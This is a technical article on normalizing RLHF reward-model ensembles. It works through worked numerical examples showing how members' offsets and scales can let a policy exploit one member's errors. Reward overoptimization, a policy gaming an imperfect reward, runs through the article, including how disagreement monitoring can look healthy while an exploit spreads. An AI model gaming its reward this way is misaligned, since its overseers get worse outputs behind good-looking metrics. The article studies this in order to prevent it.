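# Normalizing reward-model ensembles for worst-case and lower-confidence-bound optimization

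## Reward models, ensembles and conservative scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for fine-tuning a language model toward responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a single number. The language model, called the *policy*, then learns to write responses that get high numbers. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained against one for long enough tends to exploit them. One defence is to train several reward models, called the *members* of an *ensemble*, and give each response a *conservative score*, which is either the lowest score from any member or the members' average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods compare scores across members, so the members need a common zero point and a common unit. Normalization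 is any procedure that provides these.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and the response $y_l$ that lost. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to build a reward model on such data. Take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a small layer that turns the network's representation of prompt and response into one number, $r(x,y)$. Annotators never supply such a number. They only pick winners, so getting from choices to scores takes an assumption, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

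$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as an answer to $x$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ converts the score difference into this probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The score difference is therefore the log odds that a person prefers $y_1$.

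Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other. It rises to 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points lower, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks the wrong way.

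The resulting reward model is a fairly rough measure of human preferences, partly because people disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on data from some of those labelers predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

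### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Lambert (2026), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that this does not change the policy's weights. It does shift the distribution of outputs, and researchers measure the shift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n the usual formula (strictly an upper bound) is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. This gives 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for $n = 16$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

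Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ is a price: it says how much reward the policy must gain to justify one nat of drift from the reference. Its effect is easiest to see in the exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

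$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response outscores another by 1 point and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Since only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In practice, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) moves a language model toward this solution through many small updates instead of computing it directly.

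The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. Past some point, further training raises the policy's reward-model score but lowers the true quality of its responses, which is called *overoptimization*. Measuring it with people is expensive, since they would have to judge fresh responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter *gold reward model*, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, kept the rest for validation, and trained the policy against a proxy. Because the gold model could score any response at almost no cost, they could track how its score, a stand-in for true quality, diverged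 from the proxy's.

For best-of-n, they found that the gold score follows $d\,(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises until $d = a/2b$ and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. They note that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

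Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, pairing a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They concluded that the KL budget worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If so, ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization, which leaves considerable room for methods that get more out of the same preferences.

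A gold reward model is a stand-in for the truth and makes errors of its own. These errors pose the greatest risk when the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluates. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used such an evaluator and worried that its errors would match those of the smaller models, so they added a second evaluation by a large language model that had not been trained on the preference data. The second evaluation showed more overoptimization than the first.

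### Combining several members

The case for an ensemble rests on the idea that different reward models make different mistakes. To test how different, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary held-out data, these models performed almost identically. On a summarization task, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the models were used to select the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. The preference data determined how to rank ordinary responses but not the extreme ones that optimization selects.

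When only one member overrates a bad response, the other members' scores can offset the error or at least reveal disagreement. But no way of combining the scores helps if every member overrates the response, and neither does normalizing them. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases. When they trained an assistant against an ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and no member penalized the change.

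Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic study of conservative scores for language models. Their standard ensemble had five members with identical data and settings and different random seeds. Write $R_i$ for the score that member $i$ of $k$ gives to some response. The *mean*

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

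averages out errors that the members do not share. It is not conservative, because one member's wild overestimate still comes through with weight $1/k$. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports significant overoptimization against the mean of an ensemble whose members its designers had deliberately made diverse. An added penalty for disagreement removed it.

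The *minimum rule*, also known as worst-case optimization (WCO), is

$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i$$

and its rationale is that a single member which does not overestimate a response is enough to protect the policy from the rest. It has no coefficient to tune. The *mean-minus-variance rule*, or uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO), is

$$R_{\mathrm{var}} = \bar R - \lambda\, s^2, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2$$

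which makes responses expensive in proportion to how much the members disagree about them, with $\lambda$ setting the rate. The *mean-minus-SD rule* replaces the variance by its square root:

$$R_{\mathrm{SD}} = \bar R - c\, s$$

This keeps the penalty in the same unit as the scores, so the result can be read as a lower confidence bound, a deliberately low estimate of the reward. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives the rule in this form but writes the coefficient $c$ as $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty.

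In a made-up example of the rules, three members score two responses to the same prompt, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 1$.

| Response | Member scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| B | 4.6, 1.6, 1.3 | 2.50 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.01 |

The first member gives B a high score, and the other two give it middling scores. B has the higher mean because of that one high score, but each conservative rule picks A. Picking A avoids a mistake if the first member overrates B, but it gives up the better response if that member has detected a merit that the others missed.

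The rules are closer relatives than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who may put extra weight on the pessimistic members but pays for doing so. With $\tau$ as the price, the policy's guaranteed reward is

$$-\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i/\tau}\Big)$$

When the penalty for reweighting is very high, the adversary leaves the weights alone and the formula returns the mean. When the penalty is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest member, which is the minimum rule. Between these extremes, if the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance. With a large enough coefficient, however, the mean-minus-variance score drops below every member's score, which no reweighting of the members could produce. The mean-minus-SD score for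 B in the table has the same problem. The spread is also hard to estimate from a few members. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance from five members at about 71%.

### The missing zero point

All of this takes for granted that a 1.9 from one member and a 1.6 from another are readings on the same instrument. Preference training gives no such guarantee. Take a reward model $r$ and add to it any quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. For two responses to that prompt,

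$$\big[r(x,y_1) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model sees only this difference. Suppose a member scores two responses 3 and 1. The lead is 2, and the predicted preference is 88%. A second member that scores them −97 and −99 also has a lead of 2 and also predicts 88%. The two get the same loss on this pair, and on every other pair if they differ only by such constants. More data would not separate them, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt and never say whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another.

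The added constant is an *offset*. It is *global* if it is the same for all prompts and *per-prompt* if it varies between them. Training on pairwise comparisons leaves both kinds undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this is not true of reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a text is toxic.

With one reward model, the offset is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The policy stays the same because, in the solution above, the offset multiplies the weight of every response to $x$ by the same factor, $\exp(C(x)/\beta)$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels it. The offset doesn't change which response best-of-n selects either, since it shifts the scores of all $n$ candidates for a prompt equally. For a long time, practitioners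 could therefore treat the zero point as a minor detail. The InstructGPT team, for instance, added one constant to its reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. This constant fixes the global offset but leaves any variation between prompts unchanged.

The zero point starts to matter with conservative scores because they compare members' scores with each other. If members have different values of $C(x)$, Eisenstein and colleagues write, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless", and a low minimum may show only which member has the lowest zero point. Different zero points also distort the spread. The two members above agree on which response is better and by how much, yet their scores have a standard deviation of 50.

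A member's unit is set by its *scale*, the factor that stretches its score differences. Data can in principle fix the scale, because it affects the probabilities the member predicts. Multiplying the first member's scores by 2 changes the pair to 6 and 2, which raises the lead to 4 and the predicted preference from 88% to 98%. If people in fact choose the first response 88% of the time, the average loss on such pairs rises from 0.37 to 0.49, so training pushes the scores back. How closely the scales of real reward models follow people's actual choice rates is disputed.

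## How one miscalibrated member takes over the conservative score

How much harm one member's stray offset or scale does to an ensemble depends on the rule that combines the scores.

### An illustration with three members

Suppose members A, B and C score three responses to one prompt: a good one, a mediocre one, and one that exploits an error in A. The numbers are invented. The mean-minus-variance rule uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and the mean-minus-SD rule uses $c = 1$.

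| Response | Scores from A, B, C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mediocre | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Exploit | 4.0, −0.5, −0.4 | 1.03 | −0.50 | −1.17 | −1.06 |

The mean is slightly higher for the exploit, but all three conservative rules correctly score the good response higher. If we now subtract 5 from every score A gives, A's predictions and training loss stay the same.

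| Response | Scores from A, B, C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −4.0, 1.0, 0.8 | −0.73 | −4.00 | −3.40 | −3.04 |
| Mediocre | −4.8, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.47 | −4.80 | −4.25 | −3.83 |
| Exploit | −1.0, −0.5, −0.4 | −0.63 | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.90 |

Every rule now picks the exploit, and the conservative rules do so by a wider margin than the mean. The members' scores for the exploit also appear to agree. Their standard deviation is 0.26, compared with 2.31 for the good response, because A's overestimate offsets most of the gap that the shift created.

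An offset smaller than 5 is enough to change the choice. The minimum rule switches to the exploit once A's scores drop by 1.5, and both mean-minus-spread rules switch at a drop of about 2.2.

To see where these numbers come from, write each member's score as

$$R_i(x,y) = b_i\,u_i(x,y) + C_i(x)$$

where $u_i$ is the score the member would give if all members shared a zero point and a unit, $b_i > 0$ is its scale, and $C_i(x)$ is its offset. The members may still disagree about a response, so the $u_i$ can differ. Those differences are the information an ensemble is meant to supply, and the trouble comes from mixing them up with differences in $b_i$ and $C_i$.

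### The mean

For two responses to the same prompt, the difference between their mean scores is

$$\bar R(y_1) - \bar R(y_2) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,\big[u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2)\big]$$

The offsets cancel, so the exploit in the illustration leads by 0.10 both before and after the shift. The scales remain and act as weights. If one member of five has a scale of 4 and the others have a scale of 1, that member carries half of the total weight. Comparing responses by their average raw score is therefore safe against any offset, global or per-prompt, but it weights the members equally only if their scales are equal.

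### The minimum

Take equal scales first. Member A is the binding member for a response when its score is no higher than anyone else's, which means that for every other member $j$

$$u_A(x,y) - u_j(x,y) \;\le\; C_j(x) - C_A(x)$$

The right side is fixed for a given prompt, while the left side varies with the response. If A's offset is so far below the others that the right side exceeds the left for every response to that prompt, the minimum is always A's score. A's constant offset does not affect the optimal policy, so training against this ensemble amounts to training against A alone, with several times the compute.

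That loss of protection can be large. In reinforcement-learning experiments with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization under the minimum rule. Preventing it with a single reward model took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final policy. Someone who chose 0.01 believing that five members affected the score, when only one did, would have far too little regularization.

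A smaller gap does partial damage. In the illustration, the exploit wins well before A sets its minimum. Once A's scores have dropped by 1.5, the two responses tie at −0.5, with A setting the minimum for the good response and B setting it for the exploit. Any further drop lowers only the good response's minimum, until A's score for the exploit also falls below B's. The rule therefore penalizes ordinary responses for A's low zero point, but not the one response that A overrates.

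If A's zero point instead lies far above the others', A's score is never the minimum, and A in effect leaves the ensemble. This does no harm when A is the member with the exploitable error. But if A is the only member that scores some bad response low, its low score no longer reduces the conservative score, and the remaining members can all overrate the response.

With per-prompt offsets, A can determine the conservative score on one prompt and C on the next. If the offsets are large compared with real disagreement, each prompt in effect has a single reward model, chosen by an accident of training. Unlike a global offset in one member, per-prompt offsets probably leave some protection, since a habit that only A overrates raises the conservative score only on prompts where A determines it.

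Differences in scale work another way. Suppose the members share a zero point and agree completely about quality, so that $u_i = v$ for all of them. Then

$$\min_i\, b_i v = \begin{cases} b_{\min}\,v & \text{if } v \ge 0 \\ b_{\max}\,v & \text{if } v < 0 \end{cases}$$

If the members differ only in scale, the one with the smallest scale sets the worst-case score for every response above zero, and the one with the largest scale sets it for every response below zero. Optimization moves the policy toward high scores, so training eventually relies on the member whose scores change least when quality changes. Real disagreement between members makes this pattern less exact but doesn't remove it.

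The least responsive member may also be the one with the exploitable error. Suppose member B has a scale of 0.25 and the others have a scale of 1. A good response with $u_i = 2$ for every member gets 0.5 from B and 2 from the rest, so its minimum is 0.5. A worse response has $u_B = 4$, because B overrates it, and $u_i = 1.2$ for the others. Its minimum is B's score of 1.0, so it wins. On a common scale, the good response would have won by 2 to 1.2. The other members score the worse response lower, but this doesn't affect the result because B's compressed scores are below theirs for both responses.

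The effect of unequal scales under the minimum rule also depends on the zero point, even when all the members share it. If the zero point lies above all the responses under comparison, every $v$ is negative and the member with the largest scale determines the minimum.

### The mean minus the variance

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to estimate reward-model uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant approach, with the variance across members as the usual measure. Offsets enter that variance directly. With equal scales, let $D_i = C_i - \bar C$ be the amount by which member $i$'s offset exceeds the average offset. Its deviation from the mean score is then

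$$R_i - \bar R = (u_i - \bar u) + D_i$$

Squaring this and averaging over members gives

$$s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_i u_i + \mathrm{Var}(C)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance across members. The middle term contains $u_i$ instead of $u_i - \bar u$ because the $D_i$ sum to zero. The last term is the same for every response to the prompt and cannot affect which one wins. Putting $s^2$ into the rule and collecting terms gives

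$$R_{\mathrm{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - 2\lambda D_i)\,u_i \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(u) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The penalty for genuine disagreement, $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$, is unchanged, but the plain average before it has become a weighted average, in which a low offset raises a member's weight and a high offset lowers it. In the illustration, the average offset after the shift is −1.67, so $D_A = -3.33$ and $D_B = D_C = 1.67$. The weights $(1 - 2\lambda D_i)/k$ are 1.44 for A and −0.22 each for B and C, when all three should be 0.33. The weighted average favours the exploit by 4.93 points, and the penalty for genuine disagreement removes only 2.20 of them.

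A member's weight turns negative once $D_i$ exceeds $1/(2\lambda)$. Coste and colleagues reported their main best-of-n results for $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best for them. At that setting, a member whose offset is more than one point above the ensemble's average has a negative weight, so the policy can gain by lowering that member's score.

Adding 5 to A's original scores can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose B and C score a flawed response 1.0 and 0.8, the same as the good one, but A originally scores it −1.0 because only A detects the flaw. Without the offset, the rule gives the flawed response −0.14 and the good one 0.93. With the offset, it gives them 0.86 and −0.29, because A's lower score for the flawed response is now closer to the scores from B and C.

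Unequal scales can produce a similar reversal even when the members agree about everything. If $R_i = b_i v$, the rule becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{var}} = \bar b\,v - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(b)\,v^2$$

which is a parabola in quality. It peaks at $v = \bar b / (2\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(b))$ and falls from there on. For three members with scales of 0.5, 1 and 3, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the peak is at about 1.3. Past that point, a response that every member scores higher gets a lower conservative score. An ensemble like this would hold the policy back from improvements on which its members are unanimous, and a researcher looking at the gold score might well conclude that the penalty was too cautious.

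### The mean minus the standard deviation

The square root in the mean-minus-SD rule rules out a tidy decomposition, but the weights are easy to get by differentiation. If member $i$'s score rises slightly, the conservative score changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial R_{\mathrm{SD}}}{\partial R_i} = \frac{1}{k}\Big(1 - c\,\frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}\Big)$$

The corresponding rate for the variance rule is $\frac{1}{k}\big(1 - 2\lambda(R_i - \bar R)\big)$. The two differ in that the SD rule measures a member's distance from the mean in standard deviations. When offsets are much larger than genuine disagreement, that distance is approximately $D_i/s_C$, where $s_C$ is the standard deviation of the offsets, and

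$$R_{\mathrm{SD}} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1 - c\,\frac{D_i}{s_C}\Big)\,u_i + \text{constant}$$

Making all the offsets ten times larger multiplies both $D_i$ and $s_C$ by ten, so the weights don't change. Under the variance rule, they would keep growing.

If only one member's offset is far too low, that member's weight approaches $(1 + c\sqrt{k-1})/k$, and every other member's approaches $(1 - c/\sqrt{k-1})/k$. With $c = 1$, these weights are 0.80 and 0.10 for three members, and 0.60 and 0.10 for five. If the offset is far too high instead, the signs in front of $c$ swap, and with five members and $c = 1$ the weights are −0.20 for the displaced member and 0.30 for each of the others. No score in a group of $k$ can lie more than $\sqrt{k-1}$ standard deviations above the group's average, so keeping $c$ at or below $1/\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 0.5 for five members, prevents negative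 weights.

The SD rule is sturdier than the variance rule in one respect, but the approximation has no term left for genuine disagreement between members. Large offsets turn the mean-minus-SD rule into a fixed weighted average, which is no more conservative than the mean and has worse weights.

When the members agree perfectly and differ only in scale, the standard-deviation rule has a kink at zero, as the minimum does. With scales of 0.5, 1 and 3, and $c = 1$, the conservative score rises by 0.42 per unit of quality above zero and by 2.58 below it. The score keeps rising with quality as long as $c$ is smaller than the mean scale $\bar b$ divided by the standard deviation of the scales, whereas under the variance rule it eventually falls.

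The adversarial formula of Hahami and colleagues gives each member a positive weight proportional to $e^{-R_i/\tau}$. Subtracting $g$ from one member's scores multiplies its weight relative to any other member's by $e^{g/\tau}$, a factor of about 148 for $g = 5$ and $\tau = 1$. As $\tau$ decreases, the formula moves smoothly from the mean, where constant offsets don't affect how responses are ranked, to the minimum, where they can determine which member sets the score.

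### When all members share the wrong unit

Scales can also be equal and still cause trouble. Multiply every member's scores by the same factor $a$. The mean, the minimum and the mean-minus-SD score are all multiplied by $a$, and the ranking of responses stays the same. The variance, however, grows by $a^2$:

$$a\bar R - \lambda a^2 s^2 = a\,\big[\bar R - (a\lambda)\,s^2\big]$$

The variance rule now behaves as if its coefficient were $a\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is copied to an ensemble whose scores are three times as spread out, the penalty becomes three times as large relative to the scores. The SD rule's coefficient $c$ can be copied without this problem.

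Under every rule, the factor $a$ that remains outside the brackets has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by $a$, as it would with a single reward model. It makes no difference in best-of-n, which has no KL coefficient.

Hahami and colleagues propose setting $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ instead of tuning it. This limits the harm from a change of unit, because the effective coefficients, $a\lambda$ and $\beta/a$, still satisfy the same equation, and the mistake amounts to one wrong choice of $\beta$. They also suspect that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may have been absorbing miscalibration in earlier work. The algebra supports this for a wrong common unit, which a different $\lambda$ corrects exactly. Tuning $\lambda$ is less useful for correcting offsets, because the weights $1 - 2\lambda D_i$ become equal only as $\lambda$ goes to zero, which also removes the penalty for disagreement.

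### What each rule has to assume

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. They combine different people's utilities to judge whether one policy is better for society than another, but nobody knows whether one person's 5 means the same as another person's 5. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) treats conditions on such judgements as limits on the information they can use. If a ranking must stay the same under some change in the utilities, it cannot depend on anything that change alters.

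d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, surveys the results. Ranking alternatives by the sum of utilities requires a common unit and nothing more, because a separate constant for each person cancels from every comparison. He also proves a converse. The sum is the only rule that ignores such constants, treats people symmetrically, and always favours an alternative that benefits someone and harms no one. The minimum needs comparable levels, since it asks who is worst off. It does not need comparable gains, because putting everyone's utility through the same increasing function, however curved, leaves the order of the minimums unchanged.

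Replace people with members and alternatives with responses to one prompt, and the derivations above fall into place.

| Rule | Changes to members' scores that leave the ranking intact | What members must share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A different constant for each member, one scale factor for all | Unit |
| Minimum | One increasing function for all | Levels |
| Mean minus SD | One constant and one scale factor for all | Zero point and unit |
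| Mean minus variance | One constant for all | Zero point and unit, with $\lambda$ chosen for that unit |

When preference training goes well, it gives the ensemble members a common unit but not a common zero point. That is enough for the mean, but every conservative rule in the table requires more.

In his survey, d'Aspremont proves that a rule that must ignore each person's private unit of utility must also ignore private zero points, so sharing a common zero adds nothing. If such a rule also ranks one alternative above another whenever everyone gets higher utility from it, the rule must follow a single person's strict preferences. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. For an ensemble, it means that no formula applied to the raw scores of two responses can respect unanimity, draw on more than one member, and be unaffected by every member's offset and scale.

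The theorem applies to rules that use only the scores of the alternatives being compared. Normalization falls outside its scope because it also uses other scores, such as a member's average over a set of responses, to set the zero point and unit. The result then depends on which set is chosen, and the theorem gives no guidance on choosing it.

### Why later steps cannot repair the damage

Reinforcement-learning code usually adjusts rewards before using them, but this does not necessarily correct the ensemble members' offsets and scales. PPO subtracts a baseline, which is the expected reward predicted by a second network called the value model. Many implementations also *whiten* rewards, subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer alternative to PPO, has no value model. It samples a group of responses to one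 prompt and gives each an *advantage* equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

All of these adjustments act on one number per response, after the members' scores have been combined, so none of them can recover the scores that the minimum rule discarded. A value baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their expected direction, and the other adjustments apply the same constant and the same factor to competing responses.

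In the illustration, under the minimum rule with unshifted scores, GRPO would give the good, mediocre and exploiting responses advantages of 1.02, −0.05 and −0.97. After the shift, the advantages are −0.37, −0.77 and 1.13. Both sets have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so nothing in the training statistics would look unusual, but the second set trains the policy toward the exploit. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels a common factor $a$ outside the variance rule's brackets, which removes the accidental change in the KL coefficient, but it does not undo the change from $\lambda$ to $a\lambda$ inside the brackets.

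Experiments on training with several rewards illustrate how much it matters whether the rewards are normalized before or after they are summed. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, studied the common practice of summing the rewards and then applying GRPO. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and two responses in a group, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, roughly −0.71 and 0.71, although the better response satisfies only one criterion in the first case and both in the second. Their method normalizes each reward within the group before summing, which gives the two cases different advantages.

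The paper also tested whether dropping the division by the standard deviation was enough. In a tool-calling task, this variant matched the gains on a correctness reward but failed to converge on a format reward. The paper attributes the weakness to lost distinctions between combinations of rewards. Scale may also contribute, since the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

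In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of scale more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems without answer keys, using two rewards: how many of the model's other sampled answers matched a response's answer, and how confident the model was in the words it produced. One version normalized each reward separately before adding them, while the other added the raw rewards and normalized the sum. Everything else was the same, including the spread of the final advantages.

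When the raw rewards were added before normalization, the confidence reward contributed 10 to 20 times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280. With separate normalization, it peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. This is good evidence that normalizing a sum does not undo unequal scales within it. The experiment did not test a minimum, a variance penalty, or the effect of offsets. Its two rewards were also designed to measure different quantities, whereas the members of an ensemble are all meant to estimate the same one.

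Any repair must therefore adjust the members' scores before the rule combines them. *DARC* (2026), which describes a method for choosing among sampled responses, adjusts each reward model separately for every prompt because the models "may differ in scale and offset". Other remedies are to fix the zero point during reward-model training, standardize each member afterwards, or subtract each member's score for a reference response. One can also leave the scores alone, on the argument that members trained in similar ways will not diverge much.

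### Checking an ensemble for a dominant member

Under the minimum rule, the obvious check is to sample several responses to each prompt from the policy before training, score them with every member, and count how often each member binds, meaning that it gives the lowest score. In the illustration, B binds for two responses and C for one before the shift, and A binds for all three after it.

How often each member binds has to be counted within each prompt as well as over the whole dataset, for example by measuring the share of prompts on which a single member binds for nearly all the responses. If offsets vary from prompt to prompt, five members may each bind in about 20% of cases overall even though each prompt has one member that binds for all its responses.

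For the mean-minus-spread rules, the useful quantities are the implied weights. The rates of change given earlier need only the reported scores:

$$w_i^{\mathrm{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\big(1 - 2\lambda(R_i - \bar R)\big), \qquad w_i^{\mathrm{SD}} = \frac{1}{k}\Big(1 - c\,\frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}\Big)$$

Both sets of weights sum to one, and equal influence would give each member $1/k$. An extreme weight on a single response may be proper, because a member that scores a response far above the others is supposed to lose influence over it. The warning sign is a weight that stays high or low across most responses to the same prompt. Averaging $R_i - \bar R$ over those responses estimates the offset $D_i$, which can then be used to compute the weights it implies.

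These checks belong at the start of training. In the shifted illustration, the variance rule's weights at the good response are 1.42, −0.24 and −0.18, which is a clear warning sign. At the exploit they are 0.46, 0.29 and 0.26, close to an even split. As a policy learns to exploit A, it will produce more responses like the exploit, so the weights will seem to recover and the measured disagreement will shrink while the policy gets worse. Someone who monitors only the ensemble's spread could easily mistake this for success.

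A perturbation test shows whether the members' zero points affect which response is selected. It adds a different constant to each member's scores, comparable in size to the offsets that the averages suggest, and counts how often the selected response changes. The altered ensemble fits the preference data as well as the original does, so any selection that changes depended on zero points that the data did not determine.

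None of these checks can determine whether a member gives low scores to every sampled response to a prompt because its offset is too low, or because the policy's responses are poor and only that member detects it. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt are equally consistent with both explanations.

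## The case for raw scores from members trained alike

The simplest way to handle differences in offset and scale is to train the ensemble members so similarly that the differences are too small to need correcting. All members share the same pretrained network, preference data and hyperparameters, and only the random seed varies. Before training, the members are therefore exchangeable, meaning that relabeling them doesn't change the joint probability distribution of their scores. Anything in the data or optimizer that raises scores affects all members alike, so none is systematically lower than the others. Their scales should also be close because they all fit the same preference data.

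On this view, normalization does harm, because it relies on estimates. Suppose the members have equal scales, and write member $i$'s score as

$$R_i(x,y) = q(x,y) + C_i(x) + e_i(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the part of the score common to all members, $C_i$ is the offset, with variance $\tau^2$ across members, and $e_i$ is the part specific to the member and the response, with variance $v$ and independent across responses. Subtracting the member's average score over $n$ other responses to the same prompt removes $C_i$ but adds noise from the average of their $e_i$ terms. This replaces a variance of $\tau^2$ with one of $v/n$, so raw scores are better whenever $\tau^2 < v/n$. If training alike makes the offsets equal, $\tau^2$ is zero and every such correction only adds noise. The correction can also discard information, since a member's low scores on all the responses to a prompt may reflect a flaw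 that the responses share.

### Five members that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues built their ensembles this way, and their results are the best evidence for using raw scores. Their models were small by current standards, with 1.4 billion parameters in the policy and 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion in each ensemble member. A fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response in each pair. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels to imitate the rate of disagreement among human annotators. The five members of an ensemble differed in the random starting weights of the final scoring layer and in the order in which they saw the data. The paper describes no centring or rescaling of the members' scores, although the code may include such a step.

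In best-of-n, with up to 12,500 samples per prompt (about 8.4 nats), the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for a single member, by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. Under label noise, optimizing the ensemble mean led to overoptimization, but using either of the two conservative rules did not. In 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, but stopping it required the KL coefficient of 0.01 mentioned earlier. Under label noise, the mean's final score was highest with a coefficient of 0.1.

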